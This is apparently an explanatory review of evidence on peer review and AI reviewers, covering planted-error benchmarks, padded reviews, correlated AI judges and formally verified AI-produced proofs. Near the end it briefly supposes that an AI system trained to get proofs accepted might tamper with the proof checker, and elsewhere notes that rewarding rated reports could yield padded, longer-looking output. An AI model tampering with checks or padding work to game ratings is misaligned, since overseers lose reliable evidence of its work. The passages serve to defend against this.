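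The organisers randomly selected 22,467 of the conference's 44,831 reviews, and 18,946 of these received suggestions. Most of the other selected reviews were already well written. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Leaving out the selected reviews without suggestions can't explain the difference, because even if none of them were revised, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22%.

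The suggestions clearly made reviewers revise more often. Thakkar and colleagues also had two AI researchers compare 100 revised reviews with the originals, without telling them which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the team had chosen these 100 from reviews where the reviewer adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result applies only to reviewers who took most of the advice, and the large majority changed nothing.

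Neither result is a measure of accuracy, and nobody checked whether reviewers who received suggestions found more real errors, withdrew more mistaken objections or reached better verdicts. Their average scores changed much as the control group's did, and acceptance rates were similar, at 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none. Authors' replies to reviewers in the selected group were 6% longer, perhaps because the reviews gave them more to answer or just more to read.

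The system could have made reviews more accurate by pointing out what reviewers had misread. In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system's feedback pointed to a table in the paper that seemed to give the results, and the reviewer asked about a newer version instead. But such corrections were rare, because the designers allowed them only when the system was certain and could quote the passage. Most of its suggestions were for reviewers to be more specific.

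Reviewers could follow those suggestions without thinking any harder about the paper. One reviewer had complained that a paper on image classification did not cover other visual tasks. The system suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both in word for word. The questions gave the authors something clearer to answer, but the reviewer had found nothing new about the paper.

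Researchers could measure accuracy by repeating the experiment with planted errors, as Leike proposed for AI assistants, and comparing detection and false alarm rates.

### Padded reviews

Reviews at ICLR grew by an average of 80 words when reviewers revised them after receiving suggestions. Readers might prefer longer reviews whatever they contain. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues tested this at NeurIPS in 2022 and reported the results in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023). They padded ten reviews with material that added nothing, such as repeated summaries, restated headings and the paper's own abstract, which raised the average length from 268 to 755 words.

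They then showed 458 reviewers and area chairs one review each, in either its original or its padded form, together with the paper. The participants worked in related areas but had not reviewed the paper. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale, and the originals averaged 3.73. If one person rated the padded version of a review and another rated the original, the padded version had a 64% chance of getting the higher score, with ties split evenly.

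Padding raised ratings most on whether the review "covers all the required aspects", by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padded reviews covered nothing that the originals had left out. Area chairs, whose job includes weighing reviews, also rated the padded versions higher.

Length alone probably does not explain the preference for revised reviews at ICLR, because padding reviews by about 490 words at NeurIPS produced a much weaker preference than the 89% at ICLR. But the two ICLR judges saw both versions of each review, which may have made any difference in length more obvious. Reviews that adopted most of the suggestions may also have grown by more than 80 words. The NeurIPS result also gives more reason to suspect that length helped ICML's novices get high ratings.

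Authors were even less reliable judges of reviews. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 pairs of reviews in which an author had rated both, one that favoured accepting their paper and one that favoured rejecting it. The reviews in each pair were of similar length and had received similar ratings from other people, but authors scored the favourable review 1.4 points higher on average. No rewards or decisions depended on these ratings.

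Ratings of reviews were also about as inconsistent as ratings of papers. When two people rated the same two reviews and neither gave a tie, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random ratings. Goldberg and colleagues separated the ratings into the review's quality, the evaluator's leniency and leftover differences of opinion. For evaluators from outside the paper's review process, the variance of leniency was 0.44 times that of quality, and the variance of leftover differences of opinion was 1.47 times that of quality. Quality therefore accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.44 + 1.47), or about 34%, of the variation in one person's ratings. By coincidence, this almost exactly matches the figure for single reviewers of papers in the meta-analysis mentioned at the start.

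The participants had volunteered and knew they were helping with research, so they may have read more or less carefully than they would if the ratings had consequences. Ratings of reviews do have some value, since editors' ratings at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* partly reflected how many planted flaws reviewers found. Length may ordinarily be a reasonable clue to a review's quality, because a reviewer who has studied a paper usually has more to say about it, but it stops being reliable once people can earn high ratings by adding words.

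Goldberg and colleagues note that language models also favour longer answers when acting as judges, and that training on their judgements can make a model write longer answers. A developer who rewarded an AI reviewer for reports that people rated highly could likewise get longer reports that look thorough but find no more errors. The developer could instead score the reviewer on papers with known errors and on sound papers, which would not reward padding.

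## Tests of AI systems as reviewers

In 2026 several teams scored AI reviewers on papers with known errors. Some reviewers were single language models given a one-sentence prompt. Others were agents, models that work in many steps and can run code, open files or search the literature.

### How many planted errors they found

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made three altered copies of each paper, with up to four errors per copy, and kept one clean copy. The errors were misreported citations, wrong numbers, faulty mathematics and "general" faults such as an abstract that contradicts the paper. An AI model wrote the errors at three levels of severity.

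The team tested twelve systems, including its own, SKEPTHICAL, which divides the work among specialised agents that run code, check algebra by computer and read the cited papers. The table shows detection rates for the strongest systems, all given the same long instructions. The last column gives the share of each system's objections to the clean copies that a panel of AI judges rated clearly wrong.

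| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors | Wrong objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Astrophysics* | | | | | | |
| SKEPTHICAL | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 58.1% | 53.3% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% | 3.5% |
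| *Machine learning* | | | | | | |
| SKEPTHICAL | 53.3% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 76.7% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8% | 84.4% | 77.8% | 68.9% | 72.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 60.0% | 86.7% | 71.1% | 75.6% | 73.3% | 6.8% |

The best systems found 57 to 73% of even the subtle errors. Detection generally rose with severity, most clearly for citation errors. Across the capable systems, it rose from 22% of subtle citation errors to 52% of blatant ones in machine learning, and from 9% to 24% in astrophysics. General faults were an exception. In the machine learning papers, the systems found 71% of the "subtle" ones, mostly typos and notation slips, but only 45% of the "clear" ones, which matter far more to anyone relying on the work. The clear faults included mismatches between methods and results and references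 to checks that appear nowhere in the paper.

Two other tests gave similar totals. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them, the commercial tool Reviewer3 found 30, and all the systems together found 93. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) covered eight subjects, from econometrics to genomics. Their best system found 71.6% of the errors, and six models together found 83.3%.

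Small models trained specifically to write reviews found few errors. One model in Zubeldia's test was trained on about 79,000 human reviews and found fewer than 2% of the errors. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a small model whose reviews scored higher for quality, on average, than those of systems built on a model about 50 times larger. It found 27% of the logical errors planted in a set of papers, compared with 21% for the strongest rival system. A model can evidently learn to write well-regarded reviews and still miss most of a paper's errors.

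### Missing information

In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system found were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's pre-registration details and its statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader should wonder whether the researchers tried several analyses and reported only the best.

Human reviewers also tend to overlook missing information. A checklist like the one Chauvin's novices used might help AI systems too, because it requires the reviewer to check whether the paper reports each item.

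### What instructions and tools added

Zubeldia and colleagues also gave some systems a one-sentence request for a referee's report. With that prompt, Claude Code found 28.8% of the errors in astrophysics and 34.4% in machine learning, compared with 61.0% and 73.3% when it had almost 6,000 words of instructions. A 471-word version of the instructions, which mainly listed the four kinds of error to look for, produced at least three-quarters of the gain.

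These instructions described the kinds of error the team had planted. A reviewer of a real paper gets no such hint, so detection rates for unexpected kinds of error may be closer to those with the short prompt, which for GPT-5.5 were 60.5% in astrophysics and 63.9% in machine learning.

Tools helped when they provided something the model could not supply on its own. Claude Code uses the same model as one of the single-call reviewers in the table. In astrophysics, it found 12 percentage points more of the numerical errors than that reviewer and 16 points more of the mathematical ones, partly by writing short programs to check the papers' numbers. The tools made no significant difference on the machine learning papers, which contained fewer calculations to check. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code wrote no programs, although it could have.

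Citation errors show a similar pattern. One planted error said that simulations had predicted something in gas clouds, where the original text said that earlier researchers had observed it. A reviewer has to open the cited paper to be sure which is true. SKEPTHICAL does this automatically and found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did.

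SKEPTHICAL had no such lead in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models were more familiar with that literature from training and could judge many citations from memory. Also, a reader who knew the field could reject 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning without opening the cited paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. Memory is least likely to help in a new field, where overseers would most need an independent check.

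The software around a model can raise or lower the share of errors it finds. Nguyen's best system was GPT-5.5 inside OpenAIReview, an open-source program that gives the model one passage at a time, with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the paper. It found 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% when the same model read the whole paper at once. Another program, called coarse, lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's detection rate from 31.4% to 12.8%.

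### Wrong objections

The low percentages in the last column of Zubeldia's table are shares of each system's objections, not of the sound items it read, so they are not false alarm rates. SKEPTHICAL raised 106 objections to the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and the judges considered three of those objections clearly wrong. Many of the other 103 may have been correct, because the "clean" papers could still contain their authors' own mistakes. The judges also set some objections aside as ambiguous, and they often disagreed about general faults.

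Objections to a paper's mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, the judges rejected 30% of these objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with about 3% of objections about general faults. An editor could therefore trust a system's objections about general faults more than its objections to the mathematics.

A system that finds more errors may also raise more mistaken objections. With the 471-word instructions, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors, and 17.1% of its objections to clean papers were wrong. With the long instructions, it found 61.3% of the errors, and 3.4% of its objections to clean papers were wrong.

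Litvak did not count mistaken objections. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and identified 71 of the planted errors. All the systems on Litvak's leaderboard together identified 93, but they made 3,641 comments, about 364 per paper. Someone would have to sort through these comments, including many duplicates, to find those errors.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the number of comments reflects a paper's quality. They paired highly cited, prize-winning or highly scored conference papers with weak ones, and their best system made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. The count is therefore useful for ranking papers, but the system still made about 16 comments on a typical strong paper, compared with 22 on a weak one. Users of the public version of OpenAIReview approved of 1.44 comments for every one they disapproved of. They complained mainly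 about false alarms and trivial points.

### Why the human rates are a poor yardstick

Human reviewers found 25 to 34% of the major errors in the medical trials, and the best AI systems found 70 to 80% in these tests. No humans reviewed the altered papers given to the AI systems, so we can't conclude that AI systems are more than twice as good at finding errors.

The medical journals mostly planted serious weaknesses in how a trial was designed, analysed or interpreted, whereas many of Zubeldia's errors contradict another sentence in the same paper, such as an abstract that mentions 140 galaxies when the paper studies 14. Finding these contradictions takes patience more than judgement, so a machine that reads every line has an advantage.

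The score of 71 also partly reflects how difficult Litvak made the errors. The models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak replaced it with a harder one.

AI models also decided whether a comment matched a planted error. Litvak spot-checked some of these decisions and admits to "some unease". In Zubeldia's test, one of the researchers checked 132 decisions about a single paper, without knowing the AI judges' verdicts, and agreed with 96.2% of them. In all five disagreements, the AI judges had credited a system with finding an error and the researcher had not. Correcting these five decisions would lower the average detection rate on that paper from 34.8% to 31.1%. The reported rates may be slightly too high, but a correction of that size would not change the overall conclusions.

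A fair comparison would give the same altered papers to people and AI systems and allow each reviewer the same number of objections. Judges would then assess the objections without knowing whether a person or an AI system had raised them.

These rates will also go out of date quickly. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model at that time. Their own agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.5, and planted-error results for the newest models do not appear to exist yet. Newer models have usually done better, but not always. In Litvak's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56 errors and GPT-5.5 found 71, both set to reason at length, but Anthropic's Claude Opus went from 59 in version 4.6 to 52 in version 4.8.

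### Real criticisms rated by scientists

Tests with planted errors don't show whether an AI reviewer's other criticisms are worth reading. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The journals' reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and three AI agents wrote the rest after reading the manuscripts as first submitted.

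They judged whether each criticism was correct, rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and decided whether those rated above 0 came with enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer for each paper. A criticism counts in the last column below if it was correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
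|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important. GPT-5.2 outperformed the best human on the combined measure by a statistically significant margin.

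The best human reviewers still made about twice as many fully useful criticisms per paper as GPT-5.2. The scientists gave the top rating on all three measures to 544 of the best humans' criticisms and 259 of GPT-5.2's. Kim and colleagues limited AI reviews to five criticisms, while human reviews averaged 8.8. When the scientists judged the reviews as a whole, they rated GPT-5.2 as equal to or better than the best human 48.6% of the time.

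The limit may also have raised the AI systems' percentages, since a reviewer who can make only five points will leave out minor ones. Kim and colleagues, however, consider the limit a stricter standard for AI. A later experiment, in which an AI system did the judging, partly supports them. When they let the newer GPT-5.4 make up to 15 criticisms, it averaged 7.4 instead of 3.6, and the share that passed all three tests stayed around 95%. It also raised 42% of the humans' best criticisms, up from 27%.

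The scientists' ratings are also an imperfect standard. For 27 papers, two scientists rated the same criticisms and agreed about their correctness 85.8% of the time. But they considered most criticisms correct, so they would often have agreed by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.28. Averages over hundreds of criticisms are more reliable, but a single rating is weak evidence of whether a criticism is correct.

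The scientists praised the AI reviewers for inspecting the authors' code, which one said would take too much time to do regularly. Their most common complaint was that AI reviewers did not understand a field's norms. GPT-5.2, for instance, objected that a particle physics paper did not publish everything needed to reproduce its analysis. A physicist replied that researchers at CERN keep such details within the collaboration. The objection was accurate, and an outsider might reasonably question the custom, but the objection was no use to the authors.

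Other mistakes came from poor reading. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air pollution study had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper gave an equation for doing so. AI reviewers have much more time than humans for tedious checks, but they do not reliably do them.

### Two measures of overlap

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two reviewers of the same paper make the same criticism. Their headline figures are 21.0% for two AI reviewers and 3.1% for two humans, while their detailed analysis gives 20.9% and 3.4%. But they also report that 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms have a match in another's review.

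The figures for humans are consistent because they count different things. Suppose two reviewers each make nine criticisms. Comparing every criticism in one review with every criticism in the other gives 9 × 9 = 81 pairs. If two of the nine points match, the reviewers share 22% of their criticisms, but only 2 of the 81 pairs match, or 2.5%. In general, if each criticism has at most one match,

share of matching pairs = share of criticisms with a match / number of criticisms in the other review

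With human reviews averaging 8.8 criticisms, 25.8% / 8.8 gives 2.9%, close to the reported 3.1%.

The AI reviews were shorter, so the headline comparison exaggerates how much more AI reviewers repeat each other. If human reviews had also averaged 4.2 criticisms, and a quarter of those still had matches, about 6% of pairs would have matched, far below the 21% for AI. By the same formula, the 21% rate implies that up to 88% of one AI reviewer's points appeared in another's review.

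Kim and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether pairs of criticisms matched, after testing it on 164 pairs that people had labelled. The model wrongly matched 3.2% of pairs that were different, which is about the same as the true rate of matches between human reviewers. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but their estimate of the human rate depends heavily on the correction.

An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points a human reviewer made, about the same share as another human did. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists considered 82% of these correct. This is good evidence for adding one AI reviewer to a human panel, though a second or third would probably add less.

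### What a panel of AI reviewers is worth

Two reviewers may make the same criticism because it is right, so overlap between their reviews does not show that their errors are correlated. The danger is that they miss the same flaws or make the same mistaken objections.

A standard formula shows how much such correlation costs when someone averages reviewers' judgements. Suppose each of *n* reviewers makes an error with variance σ², and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of *r*. Their average then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. An average of *k* independent reviewers would have a variance of σ² / *k*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

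*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine reviewers are equivalent to nine independent reviewers if *r* is 0, but to only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99, if *r* is 0.44. Adding more reviewers hardly helps in the second case, because *k*, the equivalent number of independent reviewers, can never exceed 1 / *r*, which is 2.3.

These last figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers on tasks other than reviewing papers. The correlation of 0.44 comes from a task in which the models chose the better of two answers. In the main test, where the correlation was 0.391, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

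Later studies found similar effects in other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten models that compared pairs of answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product information for online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Worth in independent judges | Most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.391 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
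| Kohli, better answer | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.206 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Unanimity among models is therefore less reassuring than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed about a pair of sentences, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Kohli estimates that ten human judges would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of only 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison may favour people, because the human estimate treats all annotators as interchangeable and the annotators' own majority defined the right answer.

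Choosing models from different developers makes their errors only a little less correlated. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between families. The three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel came from different companies.

The formula applies to averages and, roughly, to majority votes. An editor who can confirm an objection needs only one reviewer to find the flaw, so the relevant measure is how often every reviewer misses it. Nguyen's six models had detection rates between 33.0% and 71.6%. If their misses had been independent, fewer than 1% of errors would have gone undetected by all six, but 16.7% did. In Litvak's test, independent misses would have left almost no errors undetected, yet every reviewer missed seven of the 100. Pooling reviews helps, but some errors are hard for all these systems to find.

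Giving AI reviewers different ways to check a paper may reduce the correlation between the errors they find more than using models from different companies. In Zubeldia's astrophysics papers, the errors found by SKEPTHICAL and Claude Code had a correlation of 0.27 overall, but close to zero for citations and for numbers. SKEPTHICAL read the cited papers, and Claude Code wrote its own programs. This result is tentative because it is based on only 45 errors of each kind, but it is consistent with the Spanish trials in which adding a statistician improved papers.

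### Showing an AI assessment to one reviewer

Two human reviewers' errors can also become correlated if both read the same AI report before writing their own, because both may repeat its mistakes or overlook a problem it left out. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) models a journal's choice of who sees the report and finds that the journal may do best to show it to only one reviewer. That reviewer gets help while the other investigates independently.

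A formula in *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a separate model of journal reviewing, makes the trade-off easy to calculate. In that model, each reviewer's score is a mixture of the reviewer's own estimate and the AI's:

score = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI estimate

Suppose two reviewers' own errors are independent, each with a variance of 1, while the AI's error has a variance of 1.5. Each reviewer who sees the AI report makes their score as accurate as possible by giving the AI's score a weight of *w* = 0.4, which lowers their score's error variance to 0.6. The editor then averages the two reviewers' scores.

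| Who sees the AI report | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 0.50 |
| Both reviewers | 0.42 |
| One reviewer | 0.40 |

Each reviewer scores more accurately with the AI's report, but the editor gets the most accurate average when only one reviewer sees it. When both see it, the AI's error enters both scores and does not average out. If the AI were much more accurate than the reviewers, showing the report to both would be better.

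An editor who kept the report private and gave it the right weight could lower the variance to 0.375, so this simple example does not by itself justify showing the report to anyone. The case for showing it depends on the report helping reviewers investigate, for example by pointing them to an equation they would otherwise have skipped. *Fighting Fire with Fire* adds that the report may save them time on routine checks. Reviewers' time is a growing concern at *Management Science*, where submissions rose by 22% between 2024 and 2025.

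Some reviewers already use AI privately. If two of them consult similar models without telling the editor, their errors are correlated even without an official AI report. Gans finds that an official report can then help if it replaces some of that private use, though giving it to only one reviewer may still be best. A report that arrives after the reviews can also affect them, because reviewers who know in advance what it will check can concentrate on other things.

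Gans suggests that journals compare these policies by randomly varying who receives the report and measuring how much reviewers disagree, which doesn't require knowing any paper's true quality. In the example above, the average squared difference between the two scores would be 2 if neither reviewer saw the report, 0.72 if both did and 1.6 if one did. From these three numbers, a journal could work out how accurate the reviewers and the AI are and how much the reviewers rely on the AI, and calculate which policy gives the smallest error.

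That calculation assumes that people's errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI and both reviewers miss the same flaw, that flaw causes no disagreement under any policy, so the journal would have to plant errors to learn how often this happens.

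## Cases in which authors outran their reviewers

In a few well-documented cases, authors produced results that even the best available reviewers struggled to check or had failed to discover on their own. Unlike in experiments with planted errors, nobody knew in advance what the reviewers should find. These cases have no control groups and can't be used to estimate a detection rate, but they do show what reviewers can do when an author is far ahead of them, at least in mathematics and theoretical physics.

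### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no packing of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the pyramid used for stacking cannonballs, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. According to Plus, a mathematics magazine, the proof consisted of 250 pages of conventional argument and more than three gigabytes of computer code and data.

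The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, had asked for the paper, and 12 experts began checking it in 1999. They had the whole proof and far more time than most reviewers get, but they gave up after four years. The chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he was 99% certain the proof was correct but that the panel could not certify it. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, said the attempt to verify everything had failed.

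The referees found no serious fault in the proof of the Kepler conjecture. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) quotes an account of the review in which the referees checked many specific assertions in detail and found them "essentially correct in every case". But a referee who checks many steps can still miss an error in the rest. If a proof has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a referee who checks 200 at random, and never misjudges any, has a 20% chance of finding the error.

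Mathematicians had reason to be careful with the Kepler conjecture. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang claimed a proof, and Hales later published explicit counterexamples to Hsiang's work. The journal published Hales's own proof in full nearly eight years after submission, although the referees had not fully certified it. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, writes that the referees "became exhausted and quit".

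Hales decided to bypass the referees, and in 2003 he announced a project to rewrite the proof for a proof assistant, a program that contains axioms, rules of inference and a library of theorems it has already checked. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* explains that the program accepts a new result only after checking every inference. The project mainly used HOL Light, which has ten basic rules of inference and three axioms. Every deduction has to pass through the kernel, a core of a few hundred lines of code, so a mistake elsewhere in the program should not let a false theorem through.

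The team finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 years of combined work and about half a million lines of proof. A laptop can check the main argument in about five hours, but one set of nearly a thousand inequalities takes about 5,000 hours of processor time.

The referees had been right about the theorem, but they let through an error in the hardest part of the published proof, known as the main estimate. The team also corrected hundreds of small errors while formalising the proof. Some of those may have been new, because the team used a heavily revised proof and never verified the original.

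### An answer that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to send each point to another point. If a map sends nearby points to different places, its Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, is never zero. Under the conjecture, every polynomial map whose determinant is never zero would have a polynomial inverse, so no two points anywhere could land in the same place.

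In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a casual social media post. He had found it with the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The whole map fits on a few lines:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. Checking the three points takes only school arithmetic. For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

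The mathematician Terence Tao calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it, because more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the counterexample with another proof assistant, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement.

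This is close to an ideal case for Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation. A reader doesn't need to trust the model or know how it found the map. The formula doesn't show why the example works, so mathematicians had to figure that out afterwards. In Tao's account, the three points correspond to the three ways of splitting a cubic polynomial into a linear factor and a quadratic one.

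### Nine mathematicians and a short proof

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest number grows only barely faster than *n*. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of *n*.

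The claim covers an endless series of ever larger arrangements, so nobody can confirm it by counting pairs in one picture. Someone has to follow the argument, which uses advanced number theory. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, shortened it and wrote about it.

The comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, show what kind of expertise mattered. Daniel Litt had little experience with the problem, but OpenAI asked him to check the proof because he knew the number theory, and he was soon convinced. Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had never heard of the problem. Timothy Gowers knew the problem but writes that he lacks the background in number theory for a detailed assessment. He adds that he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals*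 and the journal had asked for his quick opinion. An editor who counted nine favourable opinions as nine detailed checks would therefore have counted too many.

Victor Wang thinks the argument's length of only a few pages also helped verification go fairly smoothly. He suspects that people would have been less willing to check the details of a longer argument.

The mathematicians disagree about how far ahead of them the model was. Wood believes that a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample if it had spent a similar amount of time looking for one. Nobody had much reason to assemble such a group, since most experts thought the conjecture was true. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample and failed, and he warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. If Wood is right, the experts were checking work within their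 abilities, which is easier than overseeing an author whose methods they could not have used.

### A proof that came with its own check

The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that about *N* times the square root of log *N* operations are enough to compute the same transform, and that no method can use substantially fewer. The result applies to linear circuits, a standard model in which each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values.

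The second half of that result has no short certificate like the Jacobian map. An author can show that a faster method exists by describing one, but proving that none exists requires an argument that covers every possible circuit. OpenAI therefore released a formal proof in Lean, another proof assistant, alongside its 41-page paper.

*The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes how a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the formal proof within a day. The build took about four hours on one computer, and Ikesan found no unfinished steps or extra axioms. Ikesan also put the wrong exponent in the statement, and the check rejected it. This in effect tested the checking software with a planted error, although one altered statement is a very small test.

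The reviewer had far less work to do than the referees in the Kepler case, because the author had supplied the formal proof. Hales and his collaborators had spent years writing theirs after the referees gave up.

A mechanical check also doesn't depend on what a field believes. OpenAI proved on the same day that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues expressed extreme confidence over the decades that it was 2. Reviewers who judged the paper by whether it fit accepted opinion would have leaned towards rejecting a true result.

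### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement expresses what they meant and whether the result matters. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes this division of labour in its report on an earlier set of OpenAI's Lean proofs.

The Kepler conjecture shows what this involves. The formal version describes a packing of balls of radius 1 by the set of their centres, any two of which must be at least 2 apart. It says that for every packing there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1, a sphere of radius *r* contains at most

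πr³ / √18 + cr²

centres. A reader has to see why this is Kepler's claim. The large sphere has *r*³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing the number of centres by *r*³ gives roughly the share of space the balls fill. The bound becomes π/√18 + *c*/*r*. As the sphere grows, the second term shrinks to nothing and leaves about 0.74.

Suppose someone had mistakenly required the centres to be 3 apart. The theorem would still be true, since spreading the balls out makes a packing less dense, and the proof assistant would accept a correct proof of it. But the theorem wouldn't cover balls that touch. A definition could even be so strict that nothing satisfies it, and then any claim about all such objects would be true only because there are none. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4* (2026), by the website Go Check Yourself, tested for a fault of this kind in OpenAI's matrix work by constructing examples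 of the networks that one of the formal theorems describes. It also replayed the proof on two separately written kernels.

The written paper can also claim more than the formal proof covers. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, points out that the written paper's main theorem allows algorithms to use division, while the Lean version does not. Readers need to know an older theorem to see that this makes no difference to the exponent over infinite fields such as the real numbers. In the Kepler project, people translated the conclusion of one part of the proof from Isabelle into HOL Light by hand, and Hales calls this translation the project's weakest link.

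Proof-checking software can fail too, though Hales and colleagues consider a formal proof in HOL Light far more reliable than one that has only passed peer review, unless a user deliberately tampers with the system. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted might do that, which is a good reason to rerun the check on a clean machine, against a theorem statement that the developer wrote.

### When the answer key was wrong

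*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in physics, contributed by specialists. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers converted the answers into hard-to-guess numbers so that they could grade the agents without judging their reasoning. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 49 correctly.

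The agent's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then looked more closely and consulted the experts who had set the problems, and the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once they had corrected these, the agent's answer was right in every one of those cases.

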